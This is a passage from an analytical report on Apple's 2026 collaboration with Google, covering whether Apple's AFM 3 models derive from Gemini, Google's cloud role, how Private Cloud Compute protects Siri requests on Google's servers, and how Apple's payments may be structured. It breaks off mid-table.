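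Craig Federighi used the same phrase on stage, then added, "Together, we created the next generation of Apple Foundation models," according to the transcript of Apple's *Keynote* (2026). The companies had then adapted the models to run on devices and in PCC. NVIDIA, whose chips run Cloud Pro, likewise describes the models as "custom-built by Apple and Google". In all these accounts, the models are new and Google helped make them.

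Federighi's remarks to the press later that day sounded more like a denial. He said that Apple does not use Google's app code, the models Google offers to customers, the infrastructure on which Google serves those models, or Google Search as Siri's source of knowledge. Siri relies on a service that Apple built for current events and other facts. "The amount of the Google Assistant we use is none," Federighi concluded. But in the same talk he called Apple's models "the product of our collaboration with Google", and never said that they contain nothing from Gemini. All these denials would still be true if Google had made a version of Gemini exclusively for Apple.

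Bloomberg Law's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) reported that Apple relies on Google's models, but that the ones it uses differ from those Google uses. AppleInsider was less careful, writing that Apple had confirmed the result to be "pure Apple technology and code". That phrase was the outlet's own paraphrase and goes well beyond anything Federighi said. It is also hard to reconcile with a keynote in which he credited both companies with creating the models.

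DeepLearning.AI's *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* makes a different mistake by describing all five models as distilled from Gemini. Subramanya had said this of only four, and he had described them as refined with Gemini's outputs. It also quotes him as calling the models "distillation-based", but those were a MacRumors reporter's words.

Some form of distillation is all but stated for those four models, but it is less clear whether they also contain Gemini's parameters. Apple writes that it scaled up pre-training and lists the data it used, which suggests that it trained its own models from the beginning. It would have had much less reason to scale up pre-training if it had started from a finished Gemini model. However, Apple could have started from parameters that Google supplied and trained them much further, which would also fit phrases such as "technologies behind" and "custom-built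 in collaboration".

Simon found one trace of Google in Core Advanced. The model splits text into tokens with the same 262,144-entry vocabulary as Gemma 3, whose parameters Google publishes. Google has said that Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.0 use the same tokenizer, the software that does the splitting. A shared vocabulary makes it much easier to distil from probabilities, because the teacher's and student's probabilities then refer to the same tokens. Apple would also have needed Google's vocabulary if it had started from Google's parameters, or it could have taken only the vocabulary from Gemma, so the match shows a link to Google but not what kind.

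Cloud Pro is the most likely of the five models to be a modified Gemini. Subramanya left it out of the remark about outputs and compared its quality directly with Gemini's, and Bloomberg had reported that Google would supply such a model. But Apple said that all its models shared a common foundation. If that foundation was a set of trained parameters and Cloud Pro was built from Gemini, the other four were too. If Apple trained the foundation itself, Cloud Pro is not a modified Gemini, and its quality must come from distillation and Google's methods. "Foundation" would have to mean something looser, such as shared data, for Cloud Pro to contain Gemini's parameters while the others only learned from Gemini's answers.

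Comparing the parameters directly would answer the question, at least for the two models that Apple installs on customers' devices. But Google does not publish Gemini's parameters, and Apple's licence forbids users from reverse-engineering its software. Simon followed the licence and never opened the model's files.

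## What Google supplies as Apple's "preferred cloud provider"

Google calls itself Apple's "preferred cloud provider", but neither company has defined the term. What Apple and its suppliers have disclosed about their machines is a better guide to the "cloud technology" that the agreement covers. Apple trains its models on Google's TPU chips, as it did before the agreement, and runs its most capable models on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres.

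### Where the phrase comes from

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, used the phrase on Alphabet's earnings call of 4 February 2026, about three weeks after the joint statement. He said he was pleased to be working with Apple "as their preferred Cloud provider and to develop" Apple's next models (transcript of Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, 2026). Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, repeated the sentence almost word for word a few minutes later. Google also published Pichai's remark on its site (Pichai, 2026, *Q4 earnings call*).

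The "and" gives Google two roles, selling cloud services to Apple and helping develop Apple's models. On this reading, the cloud services could include work unrelated to Siri, such as file storage. The placement of Apple's name in the call also fits this reading. Pichai mentioned Apple at the end of the remarks on Google Cloud, after a long list of that division's customers, while Schindler put Apple first in a list of partnerships.

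At the Cloud Next conference in Las Vegas on 22 April, Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, described Google as collaborating with Apple "as their preferred cloud provider to develop" the models, according to Hall (2026), in *Google teases Gemini-powered Siri upgrade during Cloud Next keynote*. Without the "and", this version gives Google only one role, and Google might be the preferred provider only for building AI models. The omission is probably not a transcription error, because RedMonk's *Google Gemini to run AI services for all the phones* (2026) has the same wording. The two transcripts differ on the next sentence. In Hall's, the models "will help power" Apple's features, as in the joint statement, but in RedMonk's they "will now power" them.

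Pichai's version is the better evidence. Two executives read it to investors, and companies usually check such remarks carefully because misleading investors can be illegal. Kurian's version comes from a conference keynote, which is partly advertising, and he or a speechwriter may have tidied up a clumsy sentence. Still, a single "and" is weak evidence of a broad cloud contract, and neither version shows how much Apple buys.

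Some coverage overstated what Kurian said. heise online's *Google Cloud* (2026) reported that Google Cloud would "operate" the new Siri with Google's Gemini models. Kurian had talked about developing models that would help power Siri, which leaves open who would run them.

Apple does not appear to have used the phrase "preferred cloud provider" itself. In the January joint statement, it used only the term "cloud technology". In June, Apple described Google as a collaborator on its models, and its security engineers used similar language about the servers. In July, Cook referred more vaguely to "some third-party cloud". RedMonk, which has Google Cloud as a client and attended the conference at Google Cloud's expense, pointed out that the news had not come from Apple and that there was no press release. This is right about the word "preferred" but overlooks the January statement. Even Google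 Cloud (2026) left Apple out of its long written recap of the keynote, published the next day.

### What "preferred" usually means

"Preferred cloud provider" has no standard legal definition. Cloud companies tend to use the term when they announce a large customer. Often the customer has promised to spend a minimum amount over several years in return for a discount, or to consider the provider first for new projects. Sometimes the customer has mainly agreed to let the provider use its name, and the logo behind Kurian suggests that publicity was at least part of this arrangement. None of these promises would stop Apple from buying from Google's competitors. Only an exclusivity clause would do that, and the word "preferred" suggests there isn't one, since a company with an exclusive deal would have little reason to use it.

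Apple has used several cloud companies for years. In early 2018, its security guide listed Amazon's S3 and Google Cloud Platform as storing encrypted pieces of customers' iCloud files, according to MacRumors' *Apple Confirms Some Encrypted iCloud User Data is Stored on Google Cloud* (2018). Earlier editions had listed Microsoft's Azure instead of Google. By 2021, Apple was on track to spend about $300 million a year on Google's storage, 50% more than the year before, according to a report that SC Media described. Apple was also still storing iCloud data with Amazon.

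Amazon also supplies Apple with computing. At Amazon's cloud conference in December 2024, Benoit Dupin, Apple's senior director of machine learning and AI, said Apple used Amazon's services extensively for products including Siri, the App Store and Apple Music, and behind the scenes for Apple Intelligence, according to GeekWire. Apple had found Amazon's own chips more than 40% more efficient than conventional processors for running its machine-learning models. It used Amazon's cloud in more than ten regions to run search features and was considering Amazon's Trainium2 chip for pre-training its models, Data Center Dynamics reported.

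Apple's engineers explain its policy on chip vendors in *AXLearn* (Lee, Lan and colleagues, 2025), which describes the software Apple uses to train its models. Hundreds of engineers have trained thousands of models with it. The software works with GPUs such as NVIDIA's, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so Apple can train on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud or on its own servers. The engineers write that Apple "cannot rely on a single hardware vendor" because any vendor's chips can run short or change in price. They also want to let engineers choose the cheapest chips for each job.

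Six months before the agreement, Apple had a training system designed to let it switch suppliers. Apple does not disclose how it divides its work among the cloud companies, so it could have moved a good deal of it to Google since January. But nobody has reported that it has stopped using Amazon, and a company that went to this much trouble to avoid depending on one supplier would probably have resisted an exclusive contract.

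### Training on Google's chips

For years Apple would not let its AI engineers use Google's cloud. Craig Federighi repeatedly vetoed it over privacy, according to a report by The Information cited in MacRumors' *Apple Asks Google to Run Siri on Its Servers* (2026). In 2023 Google changed its security systems in ways that satisfied Apple, and Apple began using Google's cloud for AI.

Apple was already storing iCloud files on Google's servers, but storage and computing carry different risks. According to Fortune (2018), Apple breaks each file into pieces and encrypts them before storing them, and it controls the encryption, so Google cannot read the data it holds. An ordinary AI chip, however, has to work on unencrypted data. Apple could therefore reasonably store files with Google and still refuse to do its AI work there.

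Apple's first published account of its models dates from after the change. In its 2024 paper, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, Apple reported that it had trained both its server model and its on-device model on Google's TPUs. It did so again in its 2025 report of the same name:

| Apple model | Google chips | Text used in the main training stage |
|---|---|---|
| Server model, 2024 | 8,192 TPU v4 | 6.3 trillion tokens |
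| On-device model, 2024 | 2,048 TPU v5p | 6.3 trillion tokens |
| Server model, 2025 | 8,192 TPU v5p | 13.4 trillion tokens |
| AFM 3 family, 2026 | "Latest generation", number not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Apple trained its 2024 server model on eight groups of 1,024 chips. The chips within a group had fast direct connections, so they could share the work of training a single copy of the model. Each group trained its copy on a different portion of the text, and the groups kept their copies identical by combining their adjustments over the data centre's slower network. In 2025 Apple used four groups of 2,048 newer chips. In runs this large, some chip or connection is likely to fail, but Apple reported that 93% of the system's output was still usable.

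Apple doesn't say which TPU it means by the "latest generation". Google announced its eighth generation, including a chip designed for training, at the same conference where Kurian spoke about Apple. That was less than seven weeks before Apple presented the finished models, so Apple probably did most of the pre-training on the seventh generation, called Ironwood, unless Google gave it the new chips early.

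Apple had trained models on Google's TPUs since at least 2024, so its use of them in 2026 is not evidence that its new models contain any of Gemini. It trained its 2024 server model from scratch on TPUs, with no suggestion that Google's models were involved. Apple says it greatly increased pre-training for the new models. The agreement may have given Apple more chips, a better price or a guaranteed supply, but neither company has disclosed any such terms.

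### Running the finished models

Google supplies a smaller share of the computing power used each time someone asks Siri a question than of the power used to train the models. Four of the five AFM 3 models run on Apple's own chips, two on customers' devices and two on Apple's servers. The fifth, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles the hardest requests and runs on NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud. Apple says this is the first time it has extended Private Cloud Compute to another company's data centres.

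*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), written by two Google engineers, describes what Google supplies. Google provides the servers, which use Intel processors, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and Google's own Titan security chip. It also worked with Apple on a serving platform, which receives requests and runs the model, and on open-source software for the underlying machines. NVIDIA confirms that its Blackwell GPUs run Apple's models in Google Cloud. Apple, Google and NVIDIA have all said publicly that Google provides this service, which makes it one of the best-documented parts of the agreement.

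In June, Federighi denied that Siri uses the model infrastructure that Google runs for its customers, as *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation* also reports. His denial is compatible with Siri's dependence on Google Cloud, because Apple uses Google's machines to run its own model, with software that Apple controls.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much of Siri's work goes to Google's data centres. Apple uses AFM 3 Cloud for most server requests, so Google's share may be small. A request to summarise an email would probably stay on Apple's chips, whereas finding a flight in someone's email, checking whether it is late and arranging a lift from the airport is closer to what Cloud Pro is for. But the hard requests take the most computing power, so Google could handle a small fraction of requests and a large share of the computation.

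### How the hosting plan changed

In November 2025 Apple still planned to run everything on its own servers, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Chang and Hsiao's *Apple reportedly uses Gemini to upgrade Siri with privacy-focused in-house servers*. By 21 January, nine days after the joint statement, Bloomberg was reporting a plan with two stages. The first was a spring update to Siri, using the 1.2-trillion-parameter model on Apple's servers. The second, planned for September, was a full chatbot code-named Campos, using a more capable custom model comparable to Gemini 3. Apple and Google were discussing whether to run this second model on TPUs in Google's data centres, which Bloomberg called a potential policy shift for Apple. Daring Fireball's *Gurman Scoops ‘Campos’, Apple’s Codename for a Chatbot-Based Siri* (2026) agreed that it would be a shift "if that comes to pass".

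In early March The Information reported that Apple had asked Google to look into setting up servers for Siri in its data centres. *Report details Apple's plan to use Nvidia chips for the Gemini-powered Siri* (Mendes, 2026) quotes the publication's late May report that some Siri requests would go to a licensed version of Gemini in Google Cloud. By then the plan was to use NVIDIA's chips rather than TPUs. Hall wrote in April that the features planned for a separate spring update would arrive only with iOS 27.

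Apple's June announcement matched these later reports on the location and the chips. Apple presents Cloud Pro as one of its own models, built with Google, so the announcement did not confirm that the model was a licensed Gemini. The January report was right that the most capable model might go to Google's data centres, but wrong about the chips under discussion.

Apple moved to Google even though it had spare server capacity. The Information reported in March that Apple was using only about 10% of Private Cloud Compute's capacity on average and that some of the servers were still in warehouses, but also that Apple worried about a surge in demand once the new Siri came out. The type of server seems to have been at least as much of a problem as the number. Apple had designed the servers' chips for consumer devices, and they were poorly suited to a model as large as Gemini. A May 2026 update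 to *White Label Gemini on Private Cloud Compute* (2025) quotes the journalist Ryan Whitwam's summary of another report by The Information, that Apple had struggled to get the full-size Gemini running on its servers at all.

The memory requirements make this believable. Apple's M3 Ultra, a high-end Mac chip from 2025, supports at most 512 gigabytes of memory, and a 1.2-trillion-parameter model would fill about 600. Apple would have to split such a model across several machines, which would exchange data for every word of an answer. A typical server with eight Blackwell GPUs has more than a terabyte of much faster memory. This explanation assumes that Cloud Pro, whose size Apple has not disclosed, is roughly as large as the model Bloomberg described.

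Apple's reason for choosing NVIDIA's chips is less clear, since it already knew TPUs well from training models on them. Whitwam's summary suggests the reason was privacy, because Apple had reportedly signed a deal to use NVIDIA's confidential computing, which protects data from a server's operator during processing. Another possible reason is that many cloud companies rent out NVIDIA GPUs, so a model optimised for them should be easier to move to another provider than one optimised for TPUs. That would fit the policy Lee and colleagues describe, although Apple would still have to replace the parts of the system that rely on Google's Titan chip.

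## Who controls the software and user data on Google's servers

In January, Apple and Google promised that Apple Intelligence would keep running on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute (PCC). All PCC servers then used Apple-designed chips. Since 8 June, PCC has also included Google-owned servers. The promise therefore still holds as worded, even though some users' data now goes to Google's machines.

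*Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's June 2024 post introducing the system (PCC), describes Apple's own server hardware as its "root of trust", the part used to verify everything else. In June 2026, Apple wrote that its five core requirements for PCC "remain exactly the same" and that only the implementation was new. PCC now refers to a set of rules that different machines can meet, rather than to a particular kind of machine.

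Ernst & Young's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), an audit covering the year to 30 April, lists three companies, including Equinix and Digital Realty, that housed PCC servers in rented space before the move to Google. Those companies guard and cool the buildings that hold Apple's servers, while Google also supplies the servers.

Google and Apple jointly committed in January to Apple's privacy standards, which bar Google from reading Siri users' data or training Gemini on it. In June, Craig Federighi told reporters that users' requests are "never accessible to anyone", according to Bloomberg.

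### Apple's five requirements

Most cloud AI services protect data largely through policy. A provider may promise not to record users' questions, but its engineers can usually log in to a live server to fix a fault, and could copy data while they are there. Outsiders have no way to check which software the server is running. Apple wrote its requirements so that users would not have to rely on such promises:

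- Stateless computation: the server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards, even in error logs.
- Enforceable guarantees: technology must enforce the protections, and they must not depend on outside equipment that Apple cannot fully analyse.
- No privileged runtime access: engineers have no special way into a running server, even during an emergency.
- Non-targetability: an attacker cannot go after one person's data without attacking the whole system, which somebody would probably notice.
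- Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers are running the same version.

Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, the two Google engineers, write that Google's technology helps PCC meet the requirements on enforcement, privileged access and transparency. They do not list the other two requirements, which depend more on Apple's software and routing than on Google's machines.

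Apple could not simply use end-to-end encryption, as it does for iMessage, because a model has to work on unencrypted text. The requirements are meant to prevent anyone else from accessing the text during the short time it is readable on the server.

### One request, from the phone to Google and back

Suppose a user asks Siri to find their mother's flight, check whether it is late and arrange a lift from the airport. The phone decides that this is a job for AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the model that runs in Google Cloud. Apple's detailed account of what happens next dates from 2024 and describes its own servers. Since Apple says the requirements have not changed, the main steps are probably the same on Google's:

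1. The phone looks for a server. It asks a load balancer, which spreads work across the machines, for servers that can run the model. It gives the name of the model and a single-use credential, but nothing that identifies the user. The phone disguises the credential before Apple signs it and removes the disguise afterwards, so Apple can recognise its own signature without knowing whose phone it signed for. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address. Apple therefore learns that somebody wants the model, but neither Apple nor Google learns who.

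2. The phone checks the servers. Each server provides an attestation, a signed list of fingerprints of the software it is running, along with an encryption key. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from the software, and even a tiny change to the software produces a different one. The phone looks for the fingerprints in a public log of releases and sends nothing if they are missing. Only Apple can approve a release. Google, Intel and NVIDIA supply the hardware that vouches for the list, but if Google altered the software to copy users' questions, phones would refuse to use the server. At this point the question is still on the phone.

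3. The phone sends the request. It encrypts the question and the relevant emails so that only the chosen servers can read them. Google's network carries the encrypted data, so Google could see how much arrives and when. Neither Google nor Apple's load balancer has the key to read it, and NVIDIA has no part in this step.

4. The server works out the answer. It decrypts the request inside a protected area and passes it to NVIDIA's GPUs, which run the model. Google controls the building, the power and the network, so it could switch the server off, but the hardware is designed to stop it from reading the data. Apple controls the software but has given its own engineers no way to look inside. NVIDIA designed the GPUs and does not operate them.

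5. The server returns the answer in encrypted form and deletes the data. It also restarts the shared software at short intervals, which clears anything left in memory by mistake. Apple's own servers change the key to their storage at every reboot, so that nobody can read leftover files. Apple's June post does not say whether Google's servers do the same.

Checking whether the flight is late requires live information from outside the model. Welch (2026) reports in *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* that questions about current events go through an in-house Apple service. PCC can also use private information retrieval, which fetches a record from an outside server without revealing which record it fetches. Apple's security guide for PCC has a chapter on this technique, according to a table of contents that the document-tracking service ConductAtlas saved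 in July.

According to the same contents list, PCC can carry some information from one request to the next. The list describes a "Multi-Turn Agent" that handles conversations over a lasting connection, with "bounded cross-request state". PCC would need this to answer a follow-up such as "What if she lands an hour later?" In such cases, the promise of deletion probably applies when the conversation ends rather than after each message.

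The phone encrypts each request for only a few servers, which limits the damage if an attacker takes over one of them. As an invented example, if there were 10,000 servers and the phone encrypted each request for 10, an attacker with one server could read roughly one request in a thousand, and could not choose whose. The attacker would have to compromise both the relay and the load balancer to steer a particular person's requests to that server by internet address.

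This defence works best against an outsider who controls a few machines. It is much less effective against Google, because every server that runs Cloud Pro is in Google's data centres. To keep Google out, Apple has to rely mainly on the hardware and attestation.

### Extra protections on Google's machines

On an ordinary rented server, the cloud company's management software runs underneath the customer's software and can read its memory. Confidential computing is supposed to prevent this. Intel's version, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), isolates a virtual machine (a self-contained computer simulated in software) from the programs that manage it (Lugani and Narjala, 2026, *Verifiable, private AI*). NVIDIA's version isolates the work on its GPUs and encrypts data as it moves between components. Google's Titan chip protects the start-up process, so that nobody can load altered software before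 the other protections are running.

NVIDIA writes that with its technology "no one, not even the system's builders" can look at users' data. But Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, told the Confidential Computing Summit in June that confidential computing alone is not enough, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026). One danger is a side-channel attack, in which an attacker works out secrets from indirect clues such as how long a calculation takes. Whoever controls the software underneath a virtual machine is in a good position to collect such clues.

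Apple's attestation covers the host software, which manages the machine, as well as the virtual machine that runs on it. The host software is open source, which is meant to let outsiders inspect it. Apple's devices accept only PCC software that Apple has approved, so Google apparently cannot update even the host software on these servers without Apple's consent, which is more control than cloud companies normally give a customer.

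Apple added two further protections against tampered hardware. It keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in PCC, and nobody can change or remove an old entry without leaving a trace. A server secretly swapped in would not match the ledger. For components that an attacker could use to leak user data, hardware from at least two independent vendors must attest to the software. An attacker who stole the keys that Intel's chips use to sign attestations, for example, would still need to fake the second vendor's attestation. Apple has not listed the components this rule covers or said whether outsiders will be able to read the ledger.

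Krstić also presented a four-level scale of cloud AI security. At Level 0, users rely on the provider's policies. Level 1 adds sealed systems that outsiders can audit, and Level 2 adds public verification and protection against targeting. Level 3 requires defences against side-channel attacks and tampering with the hardware supply chain, and as little trust as possible in the cloud company. The scale helps identify what can go wrong, but it is not an independent rating, because Apple wrote it and its top level closely matches Apple's own design.

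Attestation can prove which software a server is running, but not that the software has no flaws or that nobody will find a way to attack the chips physically. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) therefore overstates the protection when it describes the system as cryptographic proof that no operator can see the data at any point.

Apple also knows less about the history of Google's servers than about its own. It inspects the components of its own PCC servers with high-resolution imaging at the factory, then seals each server and activates a switch that detects tampering. An outside observer monitors the checks at the data centre. For Google's servers, Apple has described the ledger but no comparable inspection. Ernst & Young found Apple's controls over setting up and checking PCC servers effective, but its audit examined a system based on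 Apple's chips and covered a period that ended more than five weeks before Apple announced the move to Google Cloud. Apple commissions a new report every quarter, so a later one could cover Google's servers.

### Whether Apple has finished the work

Apple did not have all these protections in place when it announced them. In June, it wrote that PCC on Google Cloud would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" over the summer preview. It did not say which protections were missing, so early testers of the new Siri could not know how well Google's servers protected their requests. Apple has since released Siri AI to the public. It may have completed the protections, but it does not appear to have announced this.

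Apple also promised to publish the software that runs on Google's servers, provide research tools, give researchers access to live servers in a special research mode, and update its security guide. It had promised more technical detail at the June summit, and Krstić's talk provided some. Apple had not yet released the software and tools at that point, and it does not appear to have announced their release since.

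The evidence on the guide is a little better. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that Apple expanded the guide's front page on 7 July, and classes the change as better documentation of the existing system. The contents list from that day has dozens of entries, including image generation and the analysis of home security video, but none on Google Cloud. ConductAtlas recorded a newer version on 14 August, which was still the latest it had on 21 October. It tracks only the front page, so it could have missed changes to individual chapters. Apple promised the update for "later this year", so it is not late.

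For its own servers, Apple committed in 2024 to publishing each software release within 90 days of adding it to the public log. If the same deadline applied to Google's servers, a release logged on 8 June 2026 would have been due by 6 September. But Apple did not repeat the deadline in June or say when the first release entered the log. Apple announced PCC on 10 June 2024 and released the guide, research tools and a reward programme for PCC flaws on 24 October, as its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes. At the same pace, researchers would have had the tools for Google Cloud by late October 2026.

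A user's phone can check Google's servers without examining their software, because it only compares fingerprints. But a fingerprint doesn't help a researcher who cannot examine the software it identifies. Until Apple publishes that software, outsiders have to take Apple's word that the approved version protects users' data, even though the fifth requirement was meant to make such trust unnecessary.

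### What outsiders make of it

No independent researcher appears to have published a test of PCC on Google Cloud, so outside assessments mostly comment on Apple's description. *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objects that Apple repeated its old promise after removing part of what supported it. Google's servers lack Apple's Secure Enclave, the security chip that protects the keys on Apple's own servers.

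Apple designs both the chip and the software for its own servers, so users mostly have to trust one company. On Google's servers, a serious mistake by Intel, NVIDIA or Google could also put user data at risk. The two-vendor rule reduces that risk for the most sensitive components. It also has one advantage over the old design, in which a flaw in Apple's chip could undermine the whole system.

The blog also points out that there is no reproducible build, a procedure that lets anyone turn the published source code into exactly the program that the servers run. It is true that, without one, nobody outside Apple can confirm that the source code matches the software on the servers. But Apple's main promise concerns the finished programs, which researchers can take apart and match to the log once Apple publishes them. Taking programs apart is slower and harder than reading source code, so a reproducible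 build would still be a clear improvement, especially for the open-source host software.

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how a researcher at the security company used Apple's public research tools to find a serious flaw in the version of PCC that runs on Apple's own servers. The flaw undermined PCC's privacy guarantees, and Apple paid $150,000 for the finding. Nobody has shown that it affected Google's servers. Software can pass attestation and still be unsafe, because the phone only checks that it is the approved version. The missing tools matter because the researcher could look for this flaw only with the tools Apple had released.

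Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, called Apple's design "the engineering solution to a business dependency problem". He argues that Apple needed Google's computing power and then had to find a way to use it without damaging its own reputation for privacy. His account fits reports that Apple's own servers struggled to run the full-size Gemini. But Apple's reasons for moving to Google don't affect whether the protections work.

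Sandhu also asked what would happen if a government demanded data from Google that Apple would have fought in court to protect. If PCC works as described, Google has little to hand over apart from encrypted traffic and records of when it arrived. A government could order Google to alter the software, but phones would reject the altered version unless Apple approved it. If a government forced Apple to approve that version, Apple would have to list it in the public log, and researchers could examine it once Apple published it.

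Physical access is more worrying. Google's staff work in the server buildings, and an order could require them to let investigators attach equipment to a machine. The hardware protections would then have to withstand an expert attack, and no outsider has published a test of how well they would. Apple does not appear to have replied to Sandhu.

The servers' location also affects which government could make such a demand. When InfoQ covered the system in July, Apple and Google had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions they use. *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a June post on Apple's developer forum, asked how a user could find out where PCC had processed a request, and whether companies could keep their data in a particular region. Apple had not answered by 13 June, only five days after the announcement. Without that information, a business that must keep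 its customers' data in one country cannot tell whether a hard request to Siri will send that data abroad.

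## What Apple pays and how the payment is structured

Neither Apple nor Google has disclosed what Apple pays for Gemini, for training on Google's chips or for the servers that run AFM 3 Cloud Pro. The best available figure is still about $1 billion a year, which unnamed sources gave Bloomberg before the companies had finished negotiating.

### The $1 billion figure

Bloomberg reported on 5 November 2025 that Apple was "planning to pay" about $1 billion a year for a Gemini model. The companies were still finalising the agreement, so the final price could have been higher or lower. Apple and Google did not confirm the figure in January and do not appear to have confirmed it since. No news organisation appears to have published a revised annual figure either, so a year of articles about a "$1 billion deal" has relied largely on that one report, published before the contract was signed.

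Google also now supplies more than the single model in Bloomberg's report. It helped Apple create a family of models and hosts the most capable one. The $1 billion may have covered all of this from the start, or Apple may pay for the hosting separately, in which case Bloomberg's figure could be right for the model but too low for the whole agreement.

Apple was already paying Google to store iCloud data before this agreement, about $300 million in 2021. Nobody has reported whether the $1 billion includes those storage payments.

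### "Several billion dollars" and $5 billion

Within days of the joint statement, the Financial Times published a second account. In the passage Pixel Envy quotes, a person familiar with the agreement said it "would be structured in the form of a cloud computing contract". Apple could pay Google several billion dollars over time under this arrangement.

Later coverage sounded more certain. MacRumors' *Apple's Google Gemini Deal Could Be Worth $5 Billion* says the contract "will see" Apple pay several billion dollars, and heise's *Siri 2.0* also says it will bring Google that much. The original "could" may just be a journalist's caution, but it may also mean that Apple pays for what it uses, because then nobody would know the total yet. Someone who knew the terms could give the total if the price were fixed.

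Alphabet sells Gemini through Google Cloud, along with its own TPU chips and NVIDIA's GPUs. A single cloud computing contract could therefore cover the model, the training and the hosting, and need not be mainly for renting servers. For that reason, the Financial Times account is not evidence that Apple had decided by mid-January to run Siri's largest model in Google's data centres. Bloomberg reported a week later that the companies were still discussing it.

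9to5Mac wrote that the Financial Times account "appears to confirm" a price of around $1 billion a year, then, more accurately, that the two were consistent. The Financial Times account of several billion dollars over time is also consistent with many other prices. Apple could pay $3 billion over six years, which is $500 million a year, or $6 billion over three years, which is $2 billion a year.

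The third figure is the analyst Gene Munster's estimate that the contract could be worth $5 billion to Google. The published accounts do not explain how Munster arrived at this or how many years it covers. It is tempting to divide $5 billion by $1 billion and conclude that the contract lasts five years, but many other contracts would also produce that total:

- Apple pays a flat $1 billion a year for five years.
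- Apple pays $1 billion in the first year, $1.5 billion in the second and $2.5 billion in the third, as more people use Siri.
- Apple pays $1 billion a year for four years, plus another $1 billion in server charges over the whole period.

A worse problem with the division is that the two figures may not be independent. Bloomberg's number had been public for two months, and Munster may have started from it and assumed a five-year term. In that case, dividing one figure by the other would only give back the five years Munster assumed.

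### What the rivals wanted

In June 2025, when Apple was comparing outside models for Siri, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic wanted a multibillion-dollar annual fee that would rise sharply each year. That suggests at least $2 billion a year, twice what Apple later planned to pay Google. heise also relays that Anthropic's price was too high, but gives no figure.

The two prices are not strictly comparable. Anthropic's was a demand made early in talks, when sellers tend to ask for more than they expect to get, while Google's came at the end of a negotiation. Google also had reasons to accept less, because it owns its data centres, designs its own AI chips, and had a valuable search agreement with Apple to protect. The reported $1 billion may therefore be a poor guide to what another phone maker would have to pay for a similar model.

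No price for OpenAI's models has become public. According to heise, Apple had stopped testing them long before the Gemini announcement, so the two companies may never have negotiated a price.

### Three ways to charge for a model

The annual figure does not show how Apple's payment changes when people use Siri more. That depends on how Google charges, and the three basic methods divide the risk differently between the two companies.

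Under a fixed licence fee, Apple pays a set amount to use the model, regardless of how much people use Siri. If the fee also covers hosting, Google has to provide enough servers to meet demand from Apple's customers.

Under usage-based charges, Google sets a price for each unit of work, such as an hour on a GPU or a million tokens of text, and Apple pays for the units it uses. Apple therefore pays more than planned if demand is higher than expected, and Google earns less if demand is lower.

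A minimum spending commitment combines the two. Under this structure, Apple pays the agreed minimum even if it uses less, and pays extra if it uses more.

### A hypothetical: Siri use doubles

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Google's servers handle 100 billion Siri requests a year, each of which costs Google 0.6 cents, or $600 million in total. Then use doubles to 200 billion requests, and Google's cost rises to $1.2 billion. The companies could have signed any of these contracts:

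| Contract | Apple pays before | Apple pays after | Google's profit before | Google's profit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee of $1 billion, hosting included | $1 billion | $1 billion | $400 million | Loss of $200 million |
| 1 cent per request | $1 billion | $2 billion | $400 million | $800 million |
| 1 cent per request, minimum of $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $2 billion | $900 million | $800 million |

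Under the fixed fee, Google pays the whole extra cost of $600 million and starts losing money. Under the usage charge, Apple pays another $1 billion, which covers Google's extra cost and doubles its profit. Under the minimum commitment, Apple was already paying for 150 billion requests but using only 100 billion, so the first 50 billion extra requests add nothing to its bill. Apple pays another $500 million for the rest, and Google covers the remaining $100 million of its extra cost.

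If Apple runs the model on its own servers, as it was planning in November 2025, Apple rather than Google would pay for the additional machines and electricity that rising use requires. A fixed fee therefore protects Apple from the cost of rising use only for requests that Google's servers handle.

Falling costs could matter as much as rising use. Alphabet said it cut the unit cost of running Gemini by 78% during 2025. A similar cut in the example would lower the cost of a request to about 0.13 cents. Google could then serve 200 billion requests for about $264 million, less than half what 100 billion cost before. Google would keep the savings under a fixed fee, and also under a usage charge unless the contract required it to lower the price. But Apple might not see savings on that scale, because Cloud Pro runs on NVIDIA chips with software that Apple controls.

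The real contract could easily mix these methods, with a fixed fee for the rights to Gemini and usage charges for the servers. The Financial Times account fits a contract with at least some usage charges, which are normal in cloud computing. The contract may also include a minimum commitment. Alphabet said in February that its existing cloud customers were exceeding their initial commitments by over 30%. If Apple had committed to $1 billion a year and followed that average, it would pay about $1.3 billion. But Apple can limit its use of Google's servers in a way most customers can't, because its software controls which requests go to them and which run on Apple's own machines.

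Apple's treatment of heavy users is also weak evidence that its payments to Google depend on usage. *He admit it!* (Snell, 2026) reports that users get a daily allowance of cloud-based Apple Intelligence features, and that subscribers to iCloud+, Apple's paid storage plan, may get a larger one. Apple also plans to let heavier users buy more capacity, according to *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%* (Rijo, 2026). A company that limits use and charges for more of it probably faces costs that rise with use. But the cost of running Apple's own servers also rises with use, so Apple would have reason to set an allowance even if Google charged a flat fee.

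### How large the payment is

For both companies, $1 billion a year is a small amount:

| Compared with | Size | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
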